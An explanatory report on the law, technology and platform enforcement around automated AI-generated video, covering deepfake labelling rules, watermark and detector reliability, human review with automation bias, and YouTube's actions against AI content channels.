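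The FTC has become less willing to act against companies that only supply the tools. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, an AI writing service, to stop offering a feature that generated detailed customer reviews from very little information. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The complaint had relied on what customers could do with the feature rather than on proof that they had posted fake reviews. The rule still covers businesses that publish invented testimonials.

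EU consumer law also bans false consumer reviews and endorsements, and advertising that misleads people about a product's main features. An AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is may be both a deepfake and a misleading advertisement. The operator can solve the deepfake problem with a label, but needs a more accurate picture to stop the advertisement from being misleading.

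### Election deepfakes and free speech

American courts have been much less receptive to labels on political video. In 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her candidacy. California then passed a law against materially deceptive election content. The law allowed parody only with a label as large as the biggest text in the video. Kohls sued, and in October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law. He found that the label would have filled the whole screen and drowned out the joke.

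Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. Because it restricted political speech according to its content, the state had to show that no less restrictive measure would work. He accepted that deepfakes could harm elections, but found that California could have relied on existing laws such as defamation and on people's freedom to rebut false videos. That month he also blocked a companion law that would have required large platforms to remove or label such videos, because it conflicted with their immunity under Section 230. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down a similar election law in Hawaii, in a case brought by the satirical site The Babylon Bee.

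Not every challenge has succeeded. In January 2025 a judge in Minnesota refused to suspend that state's criminal ban on election deepfakes, because one challenger had waited too long and the other, Kohls, published labeled parodies that the ban didn't cover. She did not rule that the ban was constitutional.

These decisions leave room for some labels. An unobtrusive notice is a smaller burden than one that fills the screen, and since 1985 the Supreme Court has let states require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising to prevent deception. New York's law has a good chance of surviving on that basis, and Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit against it at the end of August 2026. A law as broad as Article 50 would be harder to defend in the United States because it also covers political commentary, where courts are most suspicious of wording required by the government. But the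 argument that people can answer a false video with a true one is weaker when a fake is published the night before an election, because few voters would see the answer in time.

### A documentary, a cartoon and an advertisement

Suppose an operator's pipeline publishes three videos in December 2026, all available in Paris and New York, and nobody watches them first.

One example is a documentary about the North Sea flood of 1953 that includes AI-generated black-and-white film of a family waiting on a roof. Under EU rules the film is a deepfake, because the flood was real, the family is plausible and the scene looks like archive footage. The operator must label it from the start and can't use the lighter rule for art, because the documentary is informative. If a historian checked every line, the subtitles could be exempt from labelling, but the pictures would not be. A documentary about the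 Great Fire of London is a less clear case, because viewers know that nobody filmed the fire but might still believe that real actors performed the scenes. New York's law requires no notice for either documentary, because neither advertises anything.

The fantasy cartoon is about a dragon who runs a bakery. Nobody will mistake the dragon for a real animal, so the operator doesn't need a label in the EU, though the provider still has to mark the file. New York's law doesn't cover the cartoon. An advertisement for dragon toys wouldn't need a notice there, because the dragon isn't a human performer. If the advertisement featured the dragon's human apprentice, it might need one, because New York's definition doesn't require the character to look realistic.

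In the advertisement, a synthetic woman who appears to be in her fifties says that a face cream removed her wrinkles in two weeks. The operator must label the video in the EU, and in New York the cream's maker must disclose that she is synthetic if it knows. If the cream doesn't work, the claim is also misleading in both places. Even if the cream works as promised and the video is properly labelled, the testimonial breaks the FTC's rule because no such customer ever used the cream.

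## Do labels, watermarks and provenance records work?

They partly work. Watermarks and provenance records can reliably identify an AI-generated video if nobody has altered the file, but ordinary editing and uploading can remove them. Detectors that look for signs of AI without needing a mark often fail on videos from the newest generators. Labels make viewers less likely to believe a fake video, but in experiments about half of the people who knew a video was fake still relied on it. None of these measures normally shows whether a person watched the video before publication.

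### How each one works

A watermark is a set of small changes to the picture or sound, which often represent a string of ones and zeros. A detector built for that watermark extracts a string from the video and counts how many digits match the expected ones. About half will match by chance in an unmarked video, so the threshold for detection must be higher than that. *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) required 67 matches out of 96 for two of the watermarks it tested. In theory, fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked videos would reach that threshold.

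A generator can add a watermark while it makes the footage, or other software can add it afterwards. Fan and colleagues explain that the first approach requires access to the generator's internals, while the second also works on footage from closed commercial models.

A provenance record is a signed history of a file. Under C2PA, an industry standard, software records where a video came from, which source files went into it and how it was edited, then adds a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature to see who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the video is accurate. For example, the record for a scene of the Great Fire of London could correctly identify the generator that made it even if the narrator gives the wrong date. A missing record proves little, because many genuine videos don't have one.

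A label is the easiest of the three to leave out, because the operator or the platform has to decide to show it.

### One video, many marks

Suppose a pipeline makes a history video from ten shots from a commercial generator, five from an open model run on the operator's computer, an archive photograph and a synthetic narration. The commercial shots may have one company's watermark and the narration another's, while the other five shots have none. Each detector normally reads only its own company's watermark, so a viewer might need two detectors to check the video, and neither would show that the five unmarked shots were generated.

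The operator could instead add one watermark to the finished video, but it would also cover the archive photograph, which a detector might then report as AI-generated.

Provenance records are better suited to a mixed video because they can list each ingredient separately, such as the opening frame used in a clip or the clips used in the finished cut. But every program in the pipeline has to pass the information on. Retrying a failed clip produces new footage, and Fan and colleagues point out that a regenerated shot needs its own identity and marking record. Otherwise, the history may describe a shot that is no longer in the video.

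A watermark in a reference image, such as a portrait, may also be lost because the video generator redraws the face in every frame. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) describes an image watermark designed to carry over into video made from the picture. It survived better than earlier watermarks with two types of video generator, so an operator shouldn't assume that an ordinary image watermark will survive.

Automation makes some of this easier because the software can track which shots it generated, then mark and label them with almost no extra work. But if the final export drops a label, nobody will notice unless the operator has programmed the pipeline to check the finished file.

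### The EU code of practice

EU law sets duties to mark and label AI content but leaves the technical details open. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, fills in many of them. It has separate sections for providers and deployers.

Providers who sign must normally mark a video with both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because no single technique is good enough. Metadata can hold more information but is easy to separate from the file, while a watermark is part of the picture or sound. These providers must generally offer free detectors that give results ordinary people can understand. By 2 February 2027, their watermark detectors must work together, for example through a shared service or a readable signpost in the file that identifies the right detector. This would make the mixed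 history video easier to check, though not its unmarked shots.

The marks must withstand compression, cropping and even someone filming the screen, as far as technically feasible. But the code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognized benchmarks exist, companies can rely on their own tests, and regulators can ask to see the documentation. During drafting, WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organization that works with video, asked for public summaries of test results. Requiring these would have been useful, because outsiders otherwise have little basis for comparing companies' watermarks.

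WITNESS also wanted companies that release base models to build the marking in, and companies that adapt those models to preserve it where they can. The final code only encourages model providers to do this. It forbids signatories from promoting tools that remove marks, but the developer of an open model only has to advise users against removing metadata. Operators who must mark such a model's output themselves may therefore get little help.

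Deployers who sign must visibly label deepfakes "AI". In a video, the label must appear at the start, after interruptions such as advertisements and, where possible, at regular intervals. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the European Commission provides three icons: one for fully generated content, one for modified content, and a basic one that opens further information. Deployers can use their own equivalent. From the basic icon alone, viewers of the history video couldn't tell whether AI had invented the king's speech or only the background.

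The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari and Getty Images. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties, but Paul, Weiss expects them to face closer scrutiny. The prospect of scrutiny may persuade a well-known company to sign, but probably not an anonymous operator with a low-budget channel.

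### How well watermarks survive

Jiang and colleagues tested four watermarking methods on 1,350 videos from Stable Video Diffusion, Sora and HunyuanVideo, and used real YouTube clips to check for false alarms. When the videos were unaltered, the detectors almost never missed a watermark or raised a false alarm.

The researchers tested eight common kinds of processing, including compression and cropping, and found that some could stop a detector from recognizing a watermark. Automated pipelines routinely compress and resize clips, so an honest operator could damage a watermark by accident. Making a genuine video look watermarked was harder, but a determined attacker with full access to the detector could do that as well as hide a real watermark.

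This May 2025 test covered research methods, and the watermarks that companies use now may be stronger. Fan and colleagues note that surviving compression does not show whether a watermark can reveal that someone has changed the video.

Speed matters too if a platform wants to check every upload. One of the four methods took nearly 11 seconds to read a watermark, while the other three each took less than a twentieth of a second.

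### Detectors that don't need a mark

Forensic detectors look for traces that a generator leaves in its output, so they could in principle catch a video with no watermark or provenance record. The EU code makes detectors optional because its drafters judged that they weren't yet good enough to meet the law's requirements.

The best evidence for that judgment is *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events, and gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 AI versions. They then tested seven conventional detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the real clips. On average, the detectors caught only 2.8 to 7.5 percent of the AI clips, depending on the generator, which is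 about as well as flagging 5 percent of all videos at random would have done.

General-purpose AI models weren't a reliable alternative. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged about 63 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and only 54 percent on clips from Seedance 2.0. GPT-5.5 classified nearly every clip as real, so it was right about more than 99 percent of the real clips but detected less than 5 percent of the AI clips.

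A detector can succeed for the wrong reason. Skyra, a model trained specifically to detect AI video, probably learned to use a clip's length as a clue, because ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip in its training data was AI-generated. One version caught 34 percent of clips from the open generator Wan 2.2 when their lengths varied, but 96 percent when they all lasted about five seconds. Most of this improvement depended on the timestamps that Skyra received with the frames.

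Detection also became much harder when Liang and colleagues simulated sharing the videos on social media. The average share of AI clips caught by five setups of specially trained models fell from 46.0 to 1.4 percent.

The real first frame made the test harder for these specially trained models. They caught an average of 70.5 percent of the Wan 2.2 clips made from text alone and 42.7 percent of those that began with a real frame. The conventional detectors, however, did even worse on the clips made from text.

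Some newer detectors look more promising. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) reports 77 percent average accuracy on videos from leading commercial generators, the best result among the methods it compared. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports that the evidence its detector uses remained useful after common video compression. The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) was 86 percent accurate on one generator it hadn't seen in training, but its developers say it needs significant improvement on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. All three results come from developers' tests of their own systems, and the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested had also scored well on earlier benchmarks.

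### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the videos it flags if AI videos are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI videos and wrongly flags 1 percent of real ones. If a fraction *r* of all videos are AI-made, the probability that a flagged video is AI-made is 0.9*r* / (0.9*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)). The table shows the results for 10,000 videos.

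| AI videos among the 10,000 | AI videos flagged | Real videos flagged | Chance that a flagged video is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The same detector can therefore be much more useful to a fact-checker, who mostly examines suspicious videos, than to a platform that scans every upload. If a platform received a million real videos a day, the detector would wrongly flag 10,000. When AI videos are common, false alarms matter less, but the detector still misses one AI video in ten.

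The detectors in the crisis-video test were far worse than this imaginary one. The seven conventional detectors caught an average of 4.4 percent of clips from the commercial generators, while wrongly flagging 5 percent of real ones. If half of 10,000 videos were AI-made, such a detector would flag 220 AI videos and 250 real ones, so its warnings would not help anyone tell the two apart.

Finding a watermark can be good evidence that a video is AI-made, but not finding one is weak evidence that it is real. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are AI-made, and only half of those still have a readable watermark. A detector that wrongly flags 0.01 percent of real videos would find about 50 of the AI videos, miss the other 50 and raise about one false alarm.

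### Whether platforms pass the information on

Viewers benefit from marks only if platforms preserve and display them. Platforms usually reprocess uploaded videos, which can remove the provenance record. The EU code encourages but does not require platforms that sign it to keep the record.

In 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to several large platforms, and most of them gave viewers no sign that it was AI-generated. The same year, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that platforms had failed to label most of its AI-generated test posts. Both tests took place before the EU's duties applied, so platforms may do better now. But the tests show that even a good provenance record doesn't inform viewers if the platform doesn't use it.

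### How labels affect viewers

In the experiment about John Carter's faked bribery confession, Clark and Lewandowsky warned some participants beforehand that the video was a deepfake. Those participants gave an average guilt rating of 0.62, compared with 2.14 among those who saw the video without a warning and -0.29 in the control group. The warning removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect.

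The videos still influenced many people who believed the warnings. The three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants. Among those who had read a warning and said that the video was fake, 54 percent in the first experiment and 45 percent in the second still relied on the confession to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third, which used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the figure was 50 percent.

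The people in these videos were fictional, which may have exaggerated the effect. When judging Carter, some participants may have treated his confession as part of the story even though they knew the video was fake.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* gives stronger evidence that deepfakes still influence viewers after a warning. In each of its two experiments, 1,250 participants read an account of a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a video of a fake witness accusing a politician of being the driver. A warning lowered viewers' ratings of his guilt, but the ratings stayed above those of people who hadn't seen the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the video's effect.

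The result may also apply to real politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks did not fully restore that support.

Labels on social media may do less than the warnings in these experiments. In the hit-and-run study, the warning appeared by itself for at least five seconds before the video began, whereas a small icon in a busy feed is easy to miss. Even with a prominent warning, some people relied on other evidence. In the first Carter experiment, 52 people who had read the warning decided that the video was fake. When asked why, 32 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and only 22 mentioned the warning. As generators leave fewer flaws, viewers will have less evidence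 in the video itself to confirm a label.

A mistaken label can also make people doubt genuine evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely warned people that the real video of the actor playing Carter was a deepfake, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. The drop for the influencer was smaller and not statistically significant. A platform that used an unreliable detector to label videos automatically could therefore cast doubt on real footage of a crime.

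General warnings have a similar drawback. Reminding participants that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating for the fake Carter video to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did, but it didn't make them more likely to think the video was fake. The reminder also lowered the rating for the real video. The researchers recommend against such warnings because they may make people distrust video in general.

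It is less clear how labeling some videos affects trust in the rest. *Credibility attacks* describes some studies suggesting that people assume unlabeled items are accurate (the implied truth effect) and others suggesting that AI warnings reduce trust in everything. The hit-and-run experiments couldn't settle this, because each participant saw only one deepfake. If the implied truth effect applies to video, better labeling by honest operators could make an unlabeled fake more convincing.

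## What can automated checks, human reviewers and platforms catch?

Automated checks work well on questions that can be answered from a record, such as whether a license has expired or a clip matches a known film. They do much worse on questions of judgment, such as whether a montage is fair use. People can make those judgments, but they miss many defects when defects are rare or when software has already approved the work. Platforms act mainly after publication, and some of their best-known removals came after journalists found the channels.

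### Checks inside the pipeline

The first check is usually a filter on the prompt or script. A list of banned words is easy to run, but it finds only those words. A true-crime channel can't ban the word "killed", and a word list can't tell whether the person accused in a script committed the crime. Model providers' filters can take meaning into account, but they mainly look for forbidden material, so they can miss a false news report that looks ordinary. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked OpenAI's now-discontinued Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims, and it produced videos for 16 of them. Other generators may refuse more.

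Source checks compare the script with published information. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that splits a text into individual claims, searches the web for each one and decides whether the results support it. The system agreed with human raters on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the software correct in 76. Newer models probably do better.

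Even a perfect check of individual claims would miss some defamation. A script could accurately report that police questioned a plumber and that the killer owned a van like his, yet leave viewers convinced that the plumber was guilty. The check also covers only the words, so it would miss footage of a different flood from the one the script describes.

YouTube's Content ID is the most widely used check for copied footage and music. It compares uploads with reference files that rights holders supply. In the first half of 2021 it made about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed roughly 0.5 percent of them and won 60 percent of the disputes. The low dispute rate doesn't prove that the other claims were right, because some uploaders don't know they can object or are afraid to. An operator can upload a video privately to see any claims before releasing it, and the only drawback is the delay.

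Content ID can't find a work whose owner never supplied a reference file, and a match doesn't settle whether the use is lawful. An AI-generated Batman in a new scene may not match any reference file. Software that compares characters instead of frames could flag him if the operator gave it pictures of Batman, but someone would still have to decide whether a man in a black cape was similar enough to infringe. Justin Pierce, a lawyer quoted in Venable's *AI for Marketing and Brands*, advises against leaving fair use decisions to AI because they depend on weighing several factors.

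Face matching gets harder as the software searches more people. In 2018 tests by the US standards agency NIST, the best programs failed in about 0.2 percent of searches through a database of millions of portrait photographs. Generated faces in motion are harder to match. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match and comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is one in a million, that chance is 0.05 percent for a consent list of 500 actors and 63 percent for a database of a million people.

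An operator can confirm fairly reliably that a face belongs to an actor who signed a release. It is much harder to confirm that an invented face resembles no real person, and keeping a database of strangers' faces to check against raises privacy problems. Voice matching has the same limits. A match also doesn't show that the actor consented to this particular use, since someone may have agreed to narrate history videos but not to sell face cream.

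License checks are the best candidate for automation. A program can look up each clip and track, confirm that the license covers advertising and the countries where the video will appear, and reject anything without a record. It can't verify that the person who sold the license owned the clip. Generated footage is harder to clear because there may be no license to look up. Luminate's *Why Gen AI in Content Production Poses Legal Risks to Studios* (2025) points out that even for models trained on licensed material, the uses that contributors allowed are seldom disclosed.

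### What AI critics look for

Many pipelines also use other models as critics, but usually to improve the storytelling. In *One Sentence, One Drama*, some critics examine the opening hook, the ending and the number of twists. Others check whether props stay consistent and actions are physically plausible, and one inspects opening frames for blur and warped edges. Shi and colleagues designed the system for fiction, where these are the right checks, but none of them would help the plumber.

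The system could undo a useful correction. Shi and colleagues found that repeated revision made scripts safer but duller, so the system stores what the critics delete in an "Idea Bank". At the end, it restores the elements that don't harm the plot and that the generator can produce. If a critic had cut a false accusation because it slowed the story, the accusation might pass both tests and return to the script. Anyone adapting this design for factual video would need to mark some deletions as permanent.

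Adding critics has limited benefit because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a script contains the false claim that the London baker was hanged, a critic that makes the same mistake will approve it. Giving the critic a reliable source to check the script against should help more than adding a third model.

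### How well people catch errors

Human review fails in predictable ways. One is what psychologists call automation bias, in which people who rely on an automated aid tend to miss what it misses. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, against 97 percent for those without an aid.

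Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Radiologists of every experience level were correct about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

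This happens partly because trusting the machine is usually sensible. A reviewer who approves 50 videos without errors in a row learns that looking harder rarely finds anything, and a polished video gives few hints that its script is wrong. Even without a machine, people miss things more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a target among other objects, as a baggage screener does. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

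None of these experiments involved video, so the exact rates won't carry over, but the lessons for designing a review probably will. Airport scanners add images of fake weapons to scans of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. An operator could similarly add videos with known defects to the review queue. The reviewer should also see the sources, licenses and names behind a video, and judge it before seeing the software's result.

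How work is divided between software and reviewers also matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did help where people alone were better than the AI. That is an argument for letting software compare license numbers while people decide whether a scene is cruel or a claim is fair.

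### A thousand videos a day

Suppose an operator's pipelines make 1,000 videos a day and 20 have a serious defect, such as a false accusation. A filter flags 14 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. The operator can have people watch every video, only the 63 flagged videos, or the flagged videos plus a random 5 percent of the remaining 937. The table is based on ten-minute videos, one viewing per reviewed video, and a review cost of $15 an hour.

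| What people watch | Videos watched | Defective videos among them | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 20 | $2,500 |
| Flagged videos | 63 | 14 | $158 |
| Flagged videos and a 5% sample | 110 | 14.3 on average | $275 |

Reviewers catch the most defects for their time by checking flagged videos, because about one in 4.5 has a defect, compared with one in 156 of the rest. Reviewing the random sample adds 47 videos to the workload and catches, on average, 0.3 of the six defects that the filter missed. On 74 percent of days reviewers find none of the six in the sample, since each has a 95 percent chance of being left out (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

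A random sample therefore catches few of the defects the filter misses, but it is a good way to measure the filter. Over 30 days it would turn up about nine missed defects, and the operator could estimate from them that the filter misses roughly six a day. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 11. The nine examples would also show what kinds of defect the filter misses. Without a sample, the operator would see only the filter's successes and false alarms, and might conclude that it missed nothing.

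An operator who wants to stop more defective videos should choose the extra 47 by risk. Suppose 100 of the unflagged videos make claims about living people, and four of the six missed defects are among them. Reviewing 47 of those 100 would find 1.9 defects on average, six times as many as the random sample. It would also make sense to review videos that make medical claims, use footage without a license record or show realistic scenes of current events. Even operators with few reviewers should still check a small random sample, because their idea of what is risky may be wrong.

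The table also overstates the advantage of full review, because it counts every defect that reviewers see as caught. Only 2 percent of all the videos are defective, and people searching for something that rare may miss 16 to 30 percent of cases. Among flagged videos, 22 percent are defective, so reviewers may miss only 7 to 16 percent. If these miss rates from baggage-style searches applied to video, full review would stop 14 to 17 defective videos a day and flagged review would stop 12 or 13. Full review would still stop more, but the gap would be much smaller than in the table.

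### Does review cancel the saving?

Full human review of cheap videos removes the reason to automate them. With WeVisCut, making the 1,000 videos would cost about $900 and watching them all would cost $2,500, so no operator competing on price will voluntarily review them in full.

The objection is much weaker against targeted review. Watching the 63 flagged videos adds about 18 percent to the cost of production, or 31 percent with the random sample included. But checking facts takes longer than watching. If a reviewer spent an hour on each flagged video instead of ten minutes, reviewing them would cost $945 a day, slightly more than making the videos.

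Whether full review is worth its price depends on what it prevents. In the example, it costs about $2,340 more per day than flagged review and stops perhaps two to four more defective videos, or roughly $600 to $1,100 per additional video stopped. That is close to the $750 minimum in US statutory damages for one infringed work. Most infringements never lead to a claim, so an operator worried only about copyright might reasonably decide against full review. But a false accusation of murder can cause much larger losses for both the operator and the person accused.

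An operator can also lower the defect rate by choosing safer subjects. A channel that explains how volcanoes form, for example, is unlikely to defame anyone. Making fewer videos helps too, although operators whose profit depends on volume may be unwilling to do so.

### What studios require a person to approve

Studios have much stricter rules than most online channels, since they sell their work to buyers who expect clear rights. Netflix's 2025 guidance asks production partners to report any intended use of generative AI. According to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, most low-risk uses won't need legal review, but partners need written approval if the output includes final deliverables, a performer's likeness, personal data or other people's intellectual property.

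The guidance also sets out principles, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. The output must not substantially recreate identifiable features of copyrighted work, and tools must not store or train on production data. AI must not replace performances or union-covered work without consent. Generated material should be temporary and stay out of the finished program. A partner who answers "no" or "unsure" when asked to confirm any of these must consult Netflix. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* adds that partners should tell Netflix about AI use even when every answer is "yes".

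A fully automated pipeline would always fail the test on temporary material, because everything it makes is meant for release. Netflix gives its approval before the work begins, so that approval isn't a human review of the result. An executive could approve a generated crowd scene, and the software could later put a famous person's face in the crowd. Somebody at the studio would presumably notice before release, since people still watch the finished program, but an operator who copied only the approval form wouldn't have that protection.

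The rules also rely on honesty. Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator at Knobbe Martens, thinks they can reduce Netflix's risk, but that their effect depends on whether partners comply. The rules haven't stopped Netflix from using the technology, which it says has gone into about 300 titles.

According to Luminate, other studios mostly limit generative AI to early planning or changes to existing footage, such as making an actor look younger. Scott Mann of Flawless, which sells AI tools to filmmakers, compares generated footage to uncleared music, which no producer would put in a show. The comparison is fair, although his company benefits from that caution. A producer has to promise a buyer that the rights are in order, while a YouTube operator usually makes that promise only by accepting the terms of service, and nobody checks whether it is true.

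News organizations put more weight on accuracy. The Associated Press, whose reports many broadcasters use, told its staff in 2023 to treat AI output as unvetted source material, meaning a journalist has to confirm it before publication.

For advertising, Debevoise recommends an approval process that checks for recognizable characters and logos, celebrity likenesses, misleading pictures of products and visible AI flaws. Venable's lawyers want someone from legal or compliance to be able to reject risky material. They also warn that a policy the company ignores can become evidence against it. An operator whose website promises human review may be in a weaker position in court if it switches that review off than if it had made no such promise.

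### What the platforms' rules cover

YouTube allows automated video, but its main rule on the subject limits which channels can earn money. In July 2025 it renamed its policy on repetitious material "inauthentic content", and in July 2026 it divided the guidance into three categories. Channels can't earn money from generic or repetitive videos, from "unsatisfying or off-putting" ones that depend on shock or emotional manipulation, or from AI personas that pose as experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* stresses that the rules affect revenue, not whether videos stay online.

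YouTube told Tubefilter that this was not a new policy (*YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”*, 2026), but the published wording changed. The earlier version didn't mention expert personas or emotional manipulation, and it excluded content that was "easily replicable at scale", a phrase that fits almost any automated pipeline. The current version drops that phrase and allows automated tools if the finished video shows the creator's "creative vision". Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, explained that the same tools can help people make many good videos or many nearly identical ones, and that YouTube wants to reward only the good ones (TechRepublic, *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*, 2026).

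The rule therefore applies to the videos themselves, not to how the operator made them. A channel can earn money from sufficiently varied videos even if its operator has never watched them, but not from the same slideshow every day, however carefully a person edits it. The policy does exclude realistic fakes of celebrity deaths and natural disasters, but a varied and well-paced history channel could pass even if it gets dates wrong.

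YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-made or altered scenes. The rule dates from March 2024 and covers fake footage of real people, places and events, but not AI help with a script. It relies on uploaders to report such footage themselves, and an operator who hasn't watched a video may not know whether it needs disclosure. The safe setting for an automated pipeline is to disclose whenever it generates realistic footage.

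Likeness detection works without the uploader's help. YouTube opened it to creators in its revenue-sharing program in October 2025. A creator submits identification and a short video of their face, and the software looks for that face in other people's uploads. The creator sees the matches and can ask YouTube to remove them. At launch the tool covered faces but not voices, and it could also flag genuine clips of the person. It only helps people who have enrolled, so it wouldn't help the plumber, who probably has no channel.

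Meta also requires users to label realistic AI video and audio. In July 2025 it said Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos or posts would lose access to its payment programs for a time and get less distribution. That rule could affect a pipeline that re-cuts existing footage more than one that generates everything. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI video too, but it also bans some of it, including fake footage of crisis events and private people's likenesses used without permission.

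All these companies face the problem of scale. YouTube receives more than 20 million uploads a day, according to Tubefilter. If the average video lasted three minutes, watching each one once would take a million hours, or 125,000 people working eight-hour shifts. YouTube says its reviewers can't check every video, so they look at things like a channel's main theme, newest videos and most viewed videos. A false claim in an obscure video on a respectable channel is likely to escape this review.

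### Enforcement

In YouTube's best-known case, the platform banned two channels, Screen Culture and KH Studio, that used AI to make trailers for films that didn't exist or weren't finished. Together they had more than two million subscribers and over a billion views, according to Heise's *YouTube bans two popular channels over AI-generated fake trailers*. In 2024 a French television station apparently mistook Screen Culture's *Superman* trailer for a real one (Film Stories' *YouTube has deleted two major channels which specialised in fake film trailers*).

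YouTube stopped advertising revenue for two channels that posted fake AI movie trailers in March 2025, after an investigation by the trade publication *Deadline*. The channels made corrections and regained access to payments, then went back to misleading viewers. In December YouTube deleted both for breaking its rules on spam and misleading titles or descriptions, a spokesperson says in TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*.

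*Deadline* had also found that some studios, including Warner Bros. Discovery and Sony, claimed the advertising revenue from the trailers instead of having them removed. Those studios had detected the copying, but detection alone doesn't protect viewers when the rights holder and the platform both earn money from the video.

In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 more channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. That September it removed 20 channels in which actors posed as independent political commentators while reading scripts prepared with AI. The news site Semafor had named 13 of them earlier that week, and YouTube removed the other seven, which were related, after a review, according to Tani and Massara (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*. YouTube relied on its spam policy because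 the presenters were real people and the rule on AI personas didn't apply.

New channels keep appearing. *AI "news" channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes AI channels that drew huge audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states, and says YouTube was struggling to keep up. The following month, *AI-generated 'experts' front German-language political video network* (Euronews, 2026) reported on a large group of videos that YouTube's policy on expert personas seems to describe exactly. An anonymous operator whose channel is closed loses its subscribers but still has a working pipeline for making the videos.

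Stricter enforcement also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Constantin reports that creators who make their own videos but never appear on camera complain that YouTube's recommendations now favor visible hosts. YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video seems like "AI slop", a common term for low-quality AI content. Because people often mistake real clips for AI, such ratings would be weak evidence against any one channel, but they may still help measure whether viewers dislike what they see.

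YouTube may extend its payment rules to music. *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) reported on 5 December that YouTube planned tools to flag and discourage AI-made songs, a week after the streaming service Tidal banned them.

### How much automated video do people see?

The most cited figures come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. It examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and classed 278 as AI slop. Those 278 channels had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and Kapwing estimated their combined income at $117 million a year, according to the Daily Dot. The ten highest earners made an estimated $33.6 million of that (The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*).

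Those 278 channels are less than 2 percent of the total. AI video was much more common in a second test, where Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts (brief vertical videos) in its feed. Kapwing counted 104 of them (21 percent) as AI-generated. It also classed 33 percent as "brainrot", a broader category of mind-numbing videos that are often but not always made with AI. The two groups overlap, so their percentages can't be added. The Net Influencer headline *AI-Generated Content Accounts for Third of YouTube Shorts Feed* wrongly applies the 33 percent figure to AI-generated videos.

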